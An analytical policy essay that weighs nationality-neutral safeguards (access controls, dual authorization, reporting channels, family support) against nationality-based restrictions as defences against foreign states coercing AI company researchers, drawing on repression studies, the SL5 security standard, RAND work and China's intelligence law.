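# Whether nationality-neutral measures suffice against state coercion of AI researchers

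## How states coerce researchers, and the range of possible responses

Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hire researchers from many countries, and those researchers know or can access information that foreign governments want. To get it, a government can hack the company, pay an insider or threaten an employee. The threat may target the employee's parents, an apartment back home or the passport the employee needs to travel.

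Employers and officials disagree about how to respond. Some think safeguards that apply equally to every employee contain the risk well enough. These include support for staff under pressure, channels for reporting that pressure, and tight limits on what any one person can copy. Others think some limits based on nationality or citizenship are still necessary against the most capable states. Still others would judge each person by their ties and conduct and give citizenship little weight.

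The question became more pressing in 2026. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In December, The New York Times drew on court records and more than 20 interviews to report that Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors were also after AI companies' secrets, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence between January and mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, 2026).

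### Coercion by proxy

Adamson and Tsourapas (2020), in *At Home and Abroad*, define coercion by proxy as the use or threat of sanctions against a person inside a state's territory to repress someone who lives outside it. A slightly wider definition covers threats to relatives, associates or property within the state's reach. The method carries little political risk because police who visit a target's father at home stay inside their own jurisdiction, violate no other country's sovereignty and seldom make the news, whereas a kidnapping abroad can start a diplomatic crisis.

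A state can use this leverage to punish an emigrant for a past act, to deter a future one, or to compel one. Getting an emigrant to steal secrets requires compulsion. Adamson and Tsourapas describe a Uyghur factory worker in the Netherlands whose brother was made to telephone him by Chinese police. The police took over the call and threatened to take the brother away unless the worker supplied information on other Uyghurs there. AI companies worry that the same mechanism could be used to demand training code.

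Pressure on relatives is the form of coercion that scholars have studied most. *Going after the family* (Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy, 2022) draws on 246 interviews with Syrian, Iranian, Egyptian and Libyan activists abroad, and groups the harms to their families into five kinds: physical harm and detention; threats and harassment; forced appearances in state propaganda; lost jobs, assets or permits; and travel bans. One of its examples comes close to the situation of an AI company, because one state targeted the staff of a single employer. In a 2017 internal survey, 85 journalists at BBC Persian, more than half the staff, said that Iranian authorities had interrogated their relatives about the journalists' work. The authorities held one journalist's sister in solitary confinement for 17 days to force the journalist into an interrogation over Skype.

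States also use property and travel documents to coerce people. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained a 2013 training presentation for security officers in Xinjiang that lists methods for controlling people the party considers a threat. "Cutting off oxygen" means reducing a target's income and controlling their bank accounts. "Pulling the ladder out of the house" means barring an activist from coming home. In a secretly recorded interrogation, an officer told a parent that if their child in the United States kept writing, China would either refuse the child entry or let the child in and never out again. A second passport gives limited protection. Turkish authorities have confiscated the travel documents of dual Turkish-Dutch nationals visiting Turkey, and a Dutch official said little could be done because Turkey regards them as its own citizens. Freedom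 House, a Washington group that researches and campaigns for democracy, treats such mobility controls as a distinct method of repression.

Pressure often begins without the target's knowledge. Jiang Shengda, an artist and activist from Beijing who lives in France, learned only days before Xi Jinping's visit to Paris in May 2024 that plainclothes police had been meeting his parents for months, at home, in teahouses and in private rooms of restaurants. His parents had not wanted to worry him. On the day of his protest, the officers demanded that his father meet them in the middle of the night, and his mother called repeatedly while he waited to speak. ICIJ also reports that Hong Kong police took in the aunt and uncle of Carmen Lau, a former Hong Kong district councillor in Britain, for about five hours of questioning two days after she joined a protest in London. Nine days later they took in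 another aunt.

Coercion does not escalate in regular steps, though. The activists whom Moss and colleagues interviewed found the timing and severity of reprisals hard to predict, and they did not expect concessions to end the pressure. An Iranian editor said his colleagues had learned that if they stepped back, the authorities would see that they had found a weakness and would keep pressing. A researcher who hands over one harmless document to protect a parent may likewise face further pressure.

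### How much of it there is

The best-known count of transnational repression leaves out coercion by proxy. *Collaboration and Resistance*, Freedom House's annual survey (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), recorded 126 new incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, and found that at least 54 governments have tried to silence dissidents abroad. But its database includes only direct, physical incidents such as detentions, deportations and assaults, so it would not include a threat to someone's mother in Beijing. China accounts for 319 of the 1,375 incidents, and Gorokhovskaia described "a whole universe of digital or indirect transnational repression" beyond them (quoted in New Eurasia, *‘Escalating efforts’*).

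The evidence for indirect coercion comes from interviews and individual cases. ICIJ and its partners interviewed 105 targets of Chinese repression in 23 countries, and half said that police or state security officers had intimidated and interrogated their families. In February 2026 a Hong Kong court sentenced the father of the exiled activist Anna Kwok to eight months in prison, a case that CIVICUS Lens discusses alongside ICIJ's findings. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told ICIJ that allegations of transnational repression were "groundless".

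Neither set of interviews shows how common coercion is. Both samples consist of people who had come into political conflict with a government, and Moss and colleagues state that theirs is not statistically representative. Most of ICIJ's interviewees had never reported the threats to the authorities where they lived, because they feared retaliation or doubted that the police could help. Low official counts are therefore weak evidence that coercion is rare, and any safeguard that depends on people coming forward is likely to miss cases.

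A larger gap is that nearly all of this research concerns people whom a state wanted to silence. Staying silent is easy, but a state that wants a trade secret has to make somebody act at work, possibly many times, and at the risk of prison. Some evidence of compelled action comes from the case of the Uyghur worker in the Netherlands and from court records in which ICIJ found that Chinese authorities had forced or lured dissidents into spying on their peers. On technology, the sources are mostly officials. Senator Mark Warner said in 2019 that Chinese spy services were threatening families whose children did not come home with intellectual property. At the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), the chairman, John Moolenaar, said that officials may use family ties, business dependencies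 and immigration concerns to make people pass along information. Neither man cited a case of a coerced AI researcher. Interviews by the consultancy Gladstone AI bear on the laboratories more directly. Although the mechanism is well documented, there is little documentation of how often states use it against AI staff.

### Other ways to acquire an insider

Coercion is one of several methods states use on researchers, and a rule that works against one may do nothing about another. *Safeguarding Academia*, a 2025 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, gives examples.

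Some insiders help foreign states for money. Charles Lieber, a former chair of Harvard's chemistry department, held a contract under China's Thousand Talents Plan with a salary of up to $50,000 a month, and a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about it. Tromblay (2025), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that such schemes have led engineers inside US firms to pass on trade secrets. Nobody had to threaten Lieber's family, so a rule requiring disclosure of outside income would have covered his case where a rule about foreign relatives would not.

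Others serve a state for decades, which observers usually attribute to conviction. Cuba recruited Victor Rocha after he graduated from Yale, and he worked as a Cuban agent for more than forty years, during which he became a US ambassador. Neither a limit on Cuban nationals nor a bar on all foreigners would have applied to him.

Some people arrive already working for an intelligence service. China's Ministry of State Security recruited Ji Chaoqun before he left to study in the United States. From 2018 to 2020, a Russian intelligence officer posing as a Brazilian attended Johns Hopkins University as a graduate student. A rule against Russian nationals would have let him through because of his false nationality. A bar on all foreign persons would have kept him out, but it would also have excluded every real Brazilian.

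The available evidence does not suggest that coercion is the main cause of research theft. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), a paper from an association of intelligence and security professionals, attributes most research theft from US universities to the hope of professional advancement in China. That finding covers universities, not AI companies, and coerced people may be harder to detect than ambitious ones. Coercion and inducement can also overlap, because a state can do a family favours as well as harm. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets for the wife and infant son of a former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an office, CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

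### What a state wants from an AI developer

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. A letter to AI companies from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) compares stealing weights to taking "a finished AI product", and other thefts to taking only a blueprint. To steal weights through an employee, a state needs someone who can reach a large file and move it off the company's systems. Structural controls, which are technical and organisational limits on what any one employee can reach, copy or change, can restrict both steps.

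Algorithmic insights are harder to secure because a person can carry them in memory. They consist of knowledge about how to train or run models better, such as which of two methods failed and why. A coerced researcher could pass on a useful insight over dinner on a family visit, and no log would record it. The counterintelligence center warns that acquiring top talent can be worth more to an adversary than acquiring the technology itself.

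A state might also want to sabotage AI development. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, lists this among China's methods. Sabotage requires the ability to change something, such as training data or the code that tests a model for safety. The matching safeguard is dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action. It works unless the state has leverage over both people.

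### Four kinds of rule

A nationality-neutral measure applies to every employee with the same access, whatever their citizenship or origin. Examples include structural controls, dual authorization, confidential reporting channels, and help for staff whose families are threatened.

Under **tie-based vetting**, the employer or the government decides each person's access based on their foreign contacts, relatives, finances and conduct, with citizenship at most one factor. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a graded version. Most staff would need only basic screening, those who query unreleased models would need a closer review, and the few who could move raw weights would need the closest. The proposal borrows the "substantive contacts" test from US arms-export rules, which covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals,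 and business or financial ties. It deals mainly with foreign employees, so it is partly a nationality rule. Under a purely tie-based version, everyone with the same access would answer the same questions.

**Limits on nationals of listed states.** US export law already restricts access to technology by nationality. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Nationals of partner countries can use some licence exceptions that Chinese nationals cannot, and the government's policy under the arms-export rules is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects that AI companies may have to exclude some Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw weapons-related answers out of a model. The argument for listing particular states is that some are more capable of coercion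 than others. Moss and colleagues note that a government needs information about emigrants and their families before it can punish emigrants through their families, so governments with weak control at home are worse at it.

One possible response is to bar all foreign persons, which in US export law broadly means anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign-person employees as well. The licence requirement had the effect of a ban for 18 days, until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

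An employer can combine these. Technology control plans, a firm's written procedures for who may reach controlled technology and on what conditions, usually do.

### Four employees

Citizenship, residence, ethnicity and exposure to pressure are easy to confuse. Four hypothetical people at one American AI company, all with the same access, illustrate the differences. In these examples, X is the coercing state.

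Mira was born in X and is now a US citizen. Her parents still live in X. Tomas is a citizen of X on a work visa. His parents have died, and he has no other relatives or property in X. Lena is a citizen of X with US permanent residence. Her family has left X, but most of her savings are invested in an apartment there. Dale was born in the United States and has never visited X, but his great-grandparents came from there and he has a surname from X. He owes far more than he can repay.

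A manager who judged by surname would suspect all four. One who judged by citizenship would suspect only Tomas and Lena, and one who used the legal category of foreign person would suspect only Tomas. Yet X has the most leverage over Mira. It has less over Lena, who stands to lose money, and only a little over Tomas, who needs X to renew his passport. It has none over Dale, but he is the most likely of the four to listen to an offer of cash.

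| | Same controls for everyone | Tie-based vetting | Limit on nationals of X | Bar on all foreign persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Limits her like everyone else | Flags her parents | Misses her, if only present citizenship counts | Misses her |
| Tomas | Limits him like everyone else | Probably clears him | Restricts him | Restricts him |
| Lena | Limits her like everyone else | Flags the apartment | Restricts her, unless it exempts permanent residents | Misses her |
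| Dale | Limits him like everyone else | Flags the debt | Misses him | Misses him |

The broadest-sounding rule covers only Tomas, over whom X has little leverage. But this result depends on the four people in the example, who were chosen to make a point. If most of X's nationals at real companies have parents in X, and few other employees do, a rule about nationals would work much better than it does in the table.

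People exposed to coercion also don't always give in to it. Among the activists in *Going after the family*, those with strong convictions and strong support in their new country tended to resist openly, and those with neither went silent. An employer can provide some of that support, as the BBC did when it took the harassment of its Iranian staff to the United Nations, although the harassment continued.

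### What "suffice" means

Whether nationality-neutral measures suffice depends on the asset being protected and the adversary. Controls that would defeat a criminal gang may fail against a major intelligence service. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, grades AI security in levels. Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3. By the SL5 standard, there is no credible case that existing safeguards suffice to protect model weights from such a state. The assessments do not settle whether better nationality-neutral safeguards could.

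Nationality-neutral measures suffice when the remaining risk from a given adversary to a given asset is acceptable, considering how much further restrictions would reduce it. People tend to skip this comparison. Suppose that under good neutral controls, X has a 10 percent chance of obtaining a company's weights through an insider in a given year, and that limiting access for X's nationals would cut this to 9 percent, because Mira and Dale would keep their access. Even if a 10 percent risk is intolerable, the restriction barely reduces it, and the company would do better to work on the controls. Now suppose that for algorithmic insights, the restriction would cut the risk from 50 percent to 30 percent. Neutral controls can't remove what people remember, so a company might accept substantial drawbacks, including unfairness, for that reduction. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could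 support either conclusion for either asset.

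## The case that nationality-neutral measures suffice

A nationality rule adds little if controls that apply to everyone already remove most of the risk. People who think nationality-neutral measures suffice believe that AI companies can put such controls in place. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and the AI researcher Susan Zhang argued in June 2026 that companies should fix basic security first, and that discriminating against foreign staff would backfire.

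AI companies also have a practical reason to favor nationality-neutral measures, because many of their researchers are foreign. "Roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons," said Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's director of national security partnerships, in remarks reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances. If she used the term in its legal sense, that half doesn't include green-card holders, and a bar on all foreign persons would remove the entire half. Mulligan was not arguing about security rules, and she called the mix of nationalities both powerful and complicated.

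Much of the detail needed to make this case comes from security specialists who take no side on nationality. They have worked out what it would take to protect an AI company from a major intelligence service. Most of their proposed measures apply equally to all staff with the same access, but a few do not.

### Why the safeguards have to cover everyone

A state can create leverage over almost anyone, including people with no relatives in its territory. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which a recruiter persuades an employee to do a small favour that seems harmless, then reveals that it was a serious breach and threatens to expose the employee unless more follows. It also describes long romantic relationships that intelligence services set up for access, and friendly conversations at conferences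 in which a researcher gives away a method without noticing. None of these methods requires the target to be a foreign national. Ana Montes, who spied on the US government out of conviction, and Robert Hanssen, who did it for money, were both American citizens who had passed the government's own vetting.

Anyone can be pressured, but that is a weaker argument for relying on nationality-neutral measures than it first looks, because some people are much easier to pressure than others. A state needs less effort to question a researcher's mother than to spend a year winning a researcher's trust. The argument does establish that a company needs general safeguards whatever it decides about nationality, but it leaves open how much a nationality rule would add to them.

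Limits on access also work whatever the employee's motive. If a researcher cannot copy the model weights, it makes no difference whether somebody has threatened, paid or tricked her. The same limit stops a hacker who has stolen her password.

The claim that basic security comes first also has support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate how feasible methods of stealing algorithmic insights would be for attackers at five levels of capability. The experts thought several methods feasible even at the lowest level, which means roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. These included using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and getting information from former employees. They work mainly because the defender has made mistakes. If a company hasn't corrected those mistakes, a foreign state can exploit them more easily than it can threaten an employee's parents.

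That is good advice about what to do first, but it doesn't show that the basics are enough. Coercion probably becomes more attractive to a state as hacking becomes harder. The experts in the RAND study consistently ranked human intelligence (attacks that work through people) as the most serious category of threat to algorithmic insights.

### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025 and draws on security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of that design. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. It is meant to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and activate it within six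 months of deciding to.

Under the standard, a company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels based on what the job lets a person access, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the model weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances, and the company checks the answers against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Beyond this, the requirements increase with access.

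| Level | Screening and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Dual authorization, notice of travel |
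| SenL-5 | Same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Thiergart and colleagues do not expect vetting to catch every spy, and they cite the limits of private vetting as a reason for dual authorization. Any operation on the weights needs two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, so a SenL-4 researcher needs one just as a visiting technician does. Two authorized people must be present in those areas at all times.

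The weights sit in isolated systems called Weight Enclaves, inside a network with no outside connection. Nobody can write and run code interactively in an enclave, because every program must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. A physical limit on bandwidth also caps how fast data can leave. A thief copying out one terabyte of weights would need about 12 days at one megabyte per second, but more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. The standard does not yet set the bandwidth limit, which has to be low enough to stop a theft and high enough to let the company work.

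The standard neither requires a nationality test nor rules one out. The core of its design is nationality-neutral, because citizenship is not one of the criteria for assigning a job its level. But the rules for who passes vetting are in a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework, and a company could assign levels neutrally and still count citizenship against a candidate during vetting. Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-US citizens and of staff in international offices among their open questions. They also reproduce a general federal control on outside developers, and the discussion accompanying it includes citizenship and nationality as possible screening criteria.

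### Government help could bring a citizenship rule with it

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. A private employer cannot search intelligence files to see whether a candidate's old classmate works for a foreign service. They suggest companies may need government involvement through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers.

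The choice among these matters a great deal for the neutral position. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the US defence agency that handles clearances, non-US citizens cannot get a security clearance. At most they can get a limited authorisation, no higher than the Secret level, which covers one project and ends with it. A company that asked the government to clear all its weight custodians would therefore be adopting a citizenship rule, even if it didn't intend to. Tomas and Lena, the two citizens of X among the hypothetical employees in the previous section, could not become custodians, while Mira, who has parents in X and a US passport, could apply.

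Officials might avoid this outcome by checking foreign and American staff against the same records and warning the company about particular people. The government would then have to examine people to whom it would not grant security clearances, and tell a private firm what it found.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that two federal security agencies develop a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, accepts that the process may need exceptions to employment law and points to the nuclear industry as a precedent. His proposal does not mention citizenship.

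### One employee under pressure

Suppose Mira is a SenL-4 researcher who works on training methods. Police in X visit her parents. A week later a man calls her and says her father will be arrested unless she delivers her employer's newest model.

**Access limits** help her most. She can't enter the secure area alone, run her own code in an enclave or approve a transfer by herself, so she can truthfully tell the caller that she can't do what he wants. If X's intelligence service already knows this, it has little reason to call. But it may not know, or may not believe her, and her father could spend months in a cell while it finds out.

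The technical barrier also has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips cannot prevent attacks that combine several permitted operations into a forbidden one. Mira might be able to write a program whose steps all look innocent to a reviewer. X could also look for two people who can approve a transfer together, instead of Mira. A later section discusses how well dual authorization protects against that.

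The caller may settle for asking how the company trained the model. The main safeguard against this is compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the knowledge their work requires. A company might, for example, separate its new model designs from its methods for processing training data. At the fourth of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for insights, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and no single insider should be able to obtain the complete set. Mira could then reveal only what is in her own compartment.

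In practice, information leaks between compartments. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, so strictly separating those areas will slow a company's work. AI coding assistants with access to the whole codebase may also suggest code from a compartment that the user has no right to see.

**Monitoring** helps if Mira starts to collect material. Software can learn each employee's normal pattern and flag a researcher who opens unfamiliar folders or downloads far more than usual. Guards can search bags at the exit. The company can also give each person or team a slightly different version of a sensitive document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to whoever received it. None of these measures will detect her describing yesterday's experiment from memory, and the company can only trace a leaked copy if it sees it, which X has good reason to prevent.

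**Reporting** can begin before any threat arrives. From SenL-3 upwards, staff agree to report foreign contacts, and at RAND's fourth level those with the most sensitive access must also disclose any relationship that could expose them to coercion. The security team would already know about Mira's parents when the man called. It would have asked the same questions of Dale, the hypothetical colleague with a surname from X and no ties there.

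If she then tells the team about the call, the team can inform the FBI, preserve the evidence and help her decide what to say next. It can also suspend her access for a while, which gives her a truthful excuse and leaves X with nothing to gain from her. Nevo calls for clear procedures for AI staff to contact government agencies when they receive threats, so that employees do not have to work out in a crisis whom to call.

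Fear of suspension is also the most likely reason she would stay silent. A researcher who expects to lose her projects, and perhaps her job, may decide that one small disclosure is safer than reporting the call. She may also fear that X will find out she reported it and punish her parents.

**Family support** is the least developed of these safeguards. An employer can pay for a lawyer, give Mira leave and help her parents emigrate if X will let them go, but it cannot stop the police in X from arresting them. Nevo suggests that key staff who could undermine security on their own may eventually need special protection, but guards outside Mira's house would not protect her father. Companies have some experience with personal emergencies. OpenAI has expanded its support for employees affected by US immigration enforcement, including detention and long border inspections, according to EMARKETER's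 *Immigration policy enters the workplace*. American lawyers can contest a detention in an American court, but they have no such remedy against the police in X.

### How many people would report?

The argument that a threatened employee can report the threat instead of complying depends on people actually reporting. The public evidence on how often they do is poor. Security rules usually set out a duty to report without showing how many people fulfill it. Under guidance from the ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, government staff must report a foreign roommate and may face administrative action if they don't, but the guidance doesn't indicate how many fail to report.

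The closest evidence on whether targets would report coercion is discouraging. As the previous section noted, most of ICIJ's interviewees never reported the threats they faced. However, they were mainly activists, and few had an employer with a counterintelligence team. Employees of an AI company might report more often because the company could respond faster and more discreetly than the police, or less often because they could lose their careers by reporting.

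Even a modest reporting rate could be useful if a state has to approach several people. Suppose each target has a 20 percent chance of reporting the approach, independently of the others. The chance that the company hears of at least one approach is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ for *n* targets, or about 67 percent for five. Access limits and reporting reinforce each other, because limits force the state to recruit more people and every extra approach risks exposing the operation. If the reporting rate is 5 percent, however, the chance across five targets is only about 23 percent. A competent intelligence service will also choose the people least likely to talk, so the real figure could be lower.

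Co-workers might also notice warning signs. The federal guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce cites compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflict with co-workers. But that pattern fits a disgruntled employee better than a coerced one. Mira likes her job and has a strong reason to behave normally.

A company can influence the reporting rate by how it treats the first person to come forward. When a recruiter tricks an employee into a small breach and then threatens exposure, as in the earlier example, harsh punishment for small breaches makes the threat stronger. Promising leniency for prompt disclosure weakens it. In Mira's case, a rule that people who report a threat keep their pay and can return to their projects would help. But an employer cannot grant immunity from prosecution to someone who has already passed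 on trade secrets, so reporting is most useful at the first approach, before the employee has handed over anything.

### What the neutral position has to concede

Strong neutral measures burden everyone with the relevant access. At the fourth level of the RAND framework, staff accept restrictions on foreign travel, reviews of their publications and searches when they leave secure workspaces. At the fifth, nobody works on protected insights from home, and some employees might have to live on site. Travel restrictions are also harder on people with families abroad, even when they apply to everyone. A company that limited access by nationality would still need many of these rules to protect against the most capable states.

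The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted split over whether such measures are worthwhile. Both sides generally accepted that the security need was real and the costs were high, but they disagreed about whether particular companies should bear those costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level of protection would require without recommending one, and leave the decision to the companies.

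Delay is a more serious problem for the neutral position. A manager can impose a nationality rule in an afternoon, but secure buildings take years to construct, and chip designers need to know about security features long before production. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's page at its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, acknowledges that current best practices at AI companies fall short of SL5. It adds that, on the present course, SL5 will probably arrive only after companies reach the thresholds for automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company approaching fully automated research as a main use case for SL5. The best version of the neutral position therefore relies on defences that companies do not yet have, and that may arrive too late for the period when their designers most want them.

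The most serious difficulty is what researchers remember. Compartments reduce what each person knows, but a researcher has to know something to be useful, and that knowledge could be very valuable to a rival. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of improvements could train a comparable model with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

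For insights of this kind, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues eventually stop relying on neutral measures. At their fourth level, compartments limit the damage a planted employee can do, but they concede that such a person remains hard to detect. At the fifth, they restrict access to people within a single country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons, and rule out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. They call this a more direct but still imperfect defence against planted employees. Elsewhere in the report, they allow an "equivalent verification process" in place of clearances. Anyone who thinks neutral measures suffice even for the most sensitive insights needs to show that a company could build such a process without a citizenship test, and that it would work about as well.

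## The case that some nationality-based restrictions remain necessary

Even the RAND framework, which relies on neutral measures for most purposes, uses a single country's clearance system for the most sensitive insights. Supporters of nationality-based restrictions think any serious security plan will eventually do the same.

The best argument for nationality-based restrictions concerns a few jobs and a few states. Suppose Tomas, the citizen of X on a work visa, applies to become a custodian of the model weights. X has far more power over people within its legal reach than most states, and its law obliges him to help its intelligence services. He grew up there, so the company can't check much of what he says about his past. The officials who could help check already have more files than they can read. If the company misjudges him and he hands over the weights, nobody can get them back. The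 company should therefore turn him down unless somebody senior can explain why he is an exception.

Each of these premises is at least partly true. But some support a rule about relatives or past residence more than a rule about citizenship, and others support stricter controls on everyone.

### Leverage, and the Gladstone interviews

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes some of the most detailed public claims about pressure on AI researchers. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and staff at leading AI companies. Most of the people they quote are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they said.

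According to the intelligence professionals, Chinese pressure usually starts with something small, such as limiting a relative's healthcare or career. It can escalate to confiscating property, imprisoning relatives and physically intimidating the target inside the United States. *Going after the family* records many of the same harms. But Harris and Harris describe a "well tested escalation playbook", while the activists in that study found reprisals hard to predict. Both could be right, because officials may be following a plan that the family can't see.

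One interviewee, a former senior national security executive, described a power cut that knocked out the internet at a Berkeley dormitory. The executive said the Chinese students there panicked because they had to check in at set times, and if they didn't, a mother's insulin might not arrive or a brother might not get permission to travel. The account came from a resident assistant at the dormitory, who had spoken to counterintelligence staff. The executive gave the insulin as an example of what might happen and didn't describe a case in which it had.

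The evidence about AI companies themselves is thinner. A senior researcher at a leading company said well over half of its researchers were foreign-born and a "pretty high portion" of its employees were Chinese nationals. A former intelligence official described non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached university students in China. A former defence official thought China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading companies. None of the three described an employee who stole something because of a threat. The study also dates from April 2025. Even then, an OpenAI spokesperson said its claims about the company's security "appear outdated", according to Perrigo in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

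The interviews raise another problem for a citizenship rule. Several former defence and intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that China's Ministry of State Security selects targets by ethnicity more than by nationality. The brothers conclude that the pressure extends to some US citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or money in mainland China.

If that is correct, companies have reason to be more careful, because China might pressure more people than just their foreign staff. But a citizenship rule would miss the Americans China might pressure, as it misses Mira. A rule that covered every possible target would have to single out Americans by ancestry. It would also restrict Dale, whose surname might attract a recruiter but who has no relatives or property for X to threaten.

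Harris and Harris don't propose such a rule. They want investigators to ask people where they have travelled and where their relatives live, and to cross-check the answers. They also want continuous monitoring of staff. They accept that a national AI project would exclude people who failed its checks, but they want it to "vet, clear, and hire top talent from other countries", partly by expanding an existing programme called Limited Access Authorization. Their evidence about leverage mainly supports judging people by their ties.

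### China's National Intelligence Law

The argument from law looks more directly relevant to citizenship. At a Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing on the US national laboratories, the chairman, Mike Lee, said that China compels its citizens by law to disclose information that would serve its strategic goals (*Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025).

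The case for these restrictions usually rests on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" as the law provides. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 10 lets them use the means they need to gather intelligence at home and abroad.

Commentators disagree about whether the law is defensive. Shortly after it took effect, Murray Scot Tanner compared it in Lawfare with China's Counterespionage Law, which mainly obliges people to protect national security and stop foreign spies. He argued that the 2017 law goes further because it repeatedly obliges them to help with many kinds of intelligence work. The Diplomat (2019) cites him against people who see the law as merely defensive.

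They also disagree about whom the law binds. A Canadian member of parliament, in proceedings published by openparliament.ca, described it as compelling all Chinese nationals at home and abroad. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, takes the same view. A bulletin on Chinese laws from the NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence centre, lists narrower implications, mentioning citizens within China and US companies' Chinese staff there. Article 7 doesn't settle the matter, because it refers to citizens without saying where they live. Article 10 refers to the agencies' own operations abroad and doesn't say that citizens abroad must take part.

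Suppose the broad reading is correct, and a Chinese researcher in San Francisco has a legal duty to hand over her employer's secrets. Chinese police can't arrest her there, so to enforce the duty they need something within their reach, such as her parents, her apartment or the passport she has to renew. They could also use parents in China to put pressure on a naturalised American, without relying on Article 7. They probably did so before 2017 too, since the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice, along with some significant new principles.

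Citizenship still makes some difference. When Tomas flies home for a funeral, X can detain him or take his passport, and the US government has little standing to object on behalf of another country's citizen. Mira could call an American consulate, though it might achieve little if X still regarded her as its citizen, as Turkey does with its dual nationals. This legal difference strengthens the case for treating citizenship as one risk factor, but it doesn't show that citizenship matters more than having a parent in X.

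### Checking a life lived in a closed country

In the first section's comparison of four employees, tie-based vetting would probably clear Tomas, who has no relatives or property left in X. A real employer would have only his word that he has no such ties. He could have a sister there he hasn't mentioned, or owe an official a favour. X's government holds the records that could confirm his account, and it can alter them or refuse to release them.

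The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators argued in a letter to the energy secretary that vetting can't identify scientists' affiliations with the Chinese Communist Party, which has 98 million members. They added that the regime could compel scientists with no apparent link to it.

A company that would rather judge people by their ties than by their nationality faces a serious problem, because it can ask Tomas more questions but can't check his answers. One advantage of support, reporting channels and access limits is that they don't depend on knowing his past.

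But how hard a past is to check depends on where the person lived. Mira was born in X, and her becoming a US citizen didn't give investigators access to X's archives. A citizen of X who grew up in Toronto, though, has Canadian school, bank and police records that an investigator could examine with her consent. The premise therefore supports extra caution about anyone who spent many years where checks are impossible, whatever their current passport. Citizenship is a rough substitute for where someone has lived, although it is much quicker to establish.

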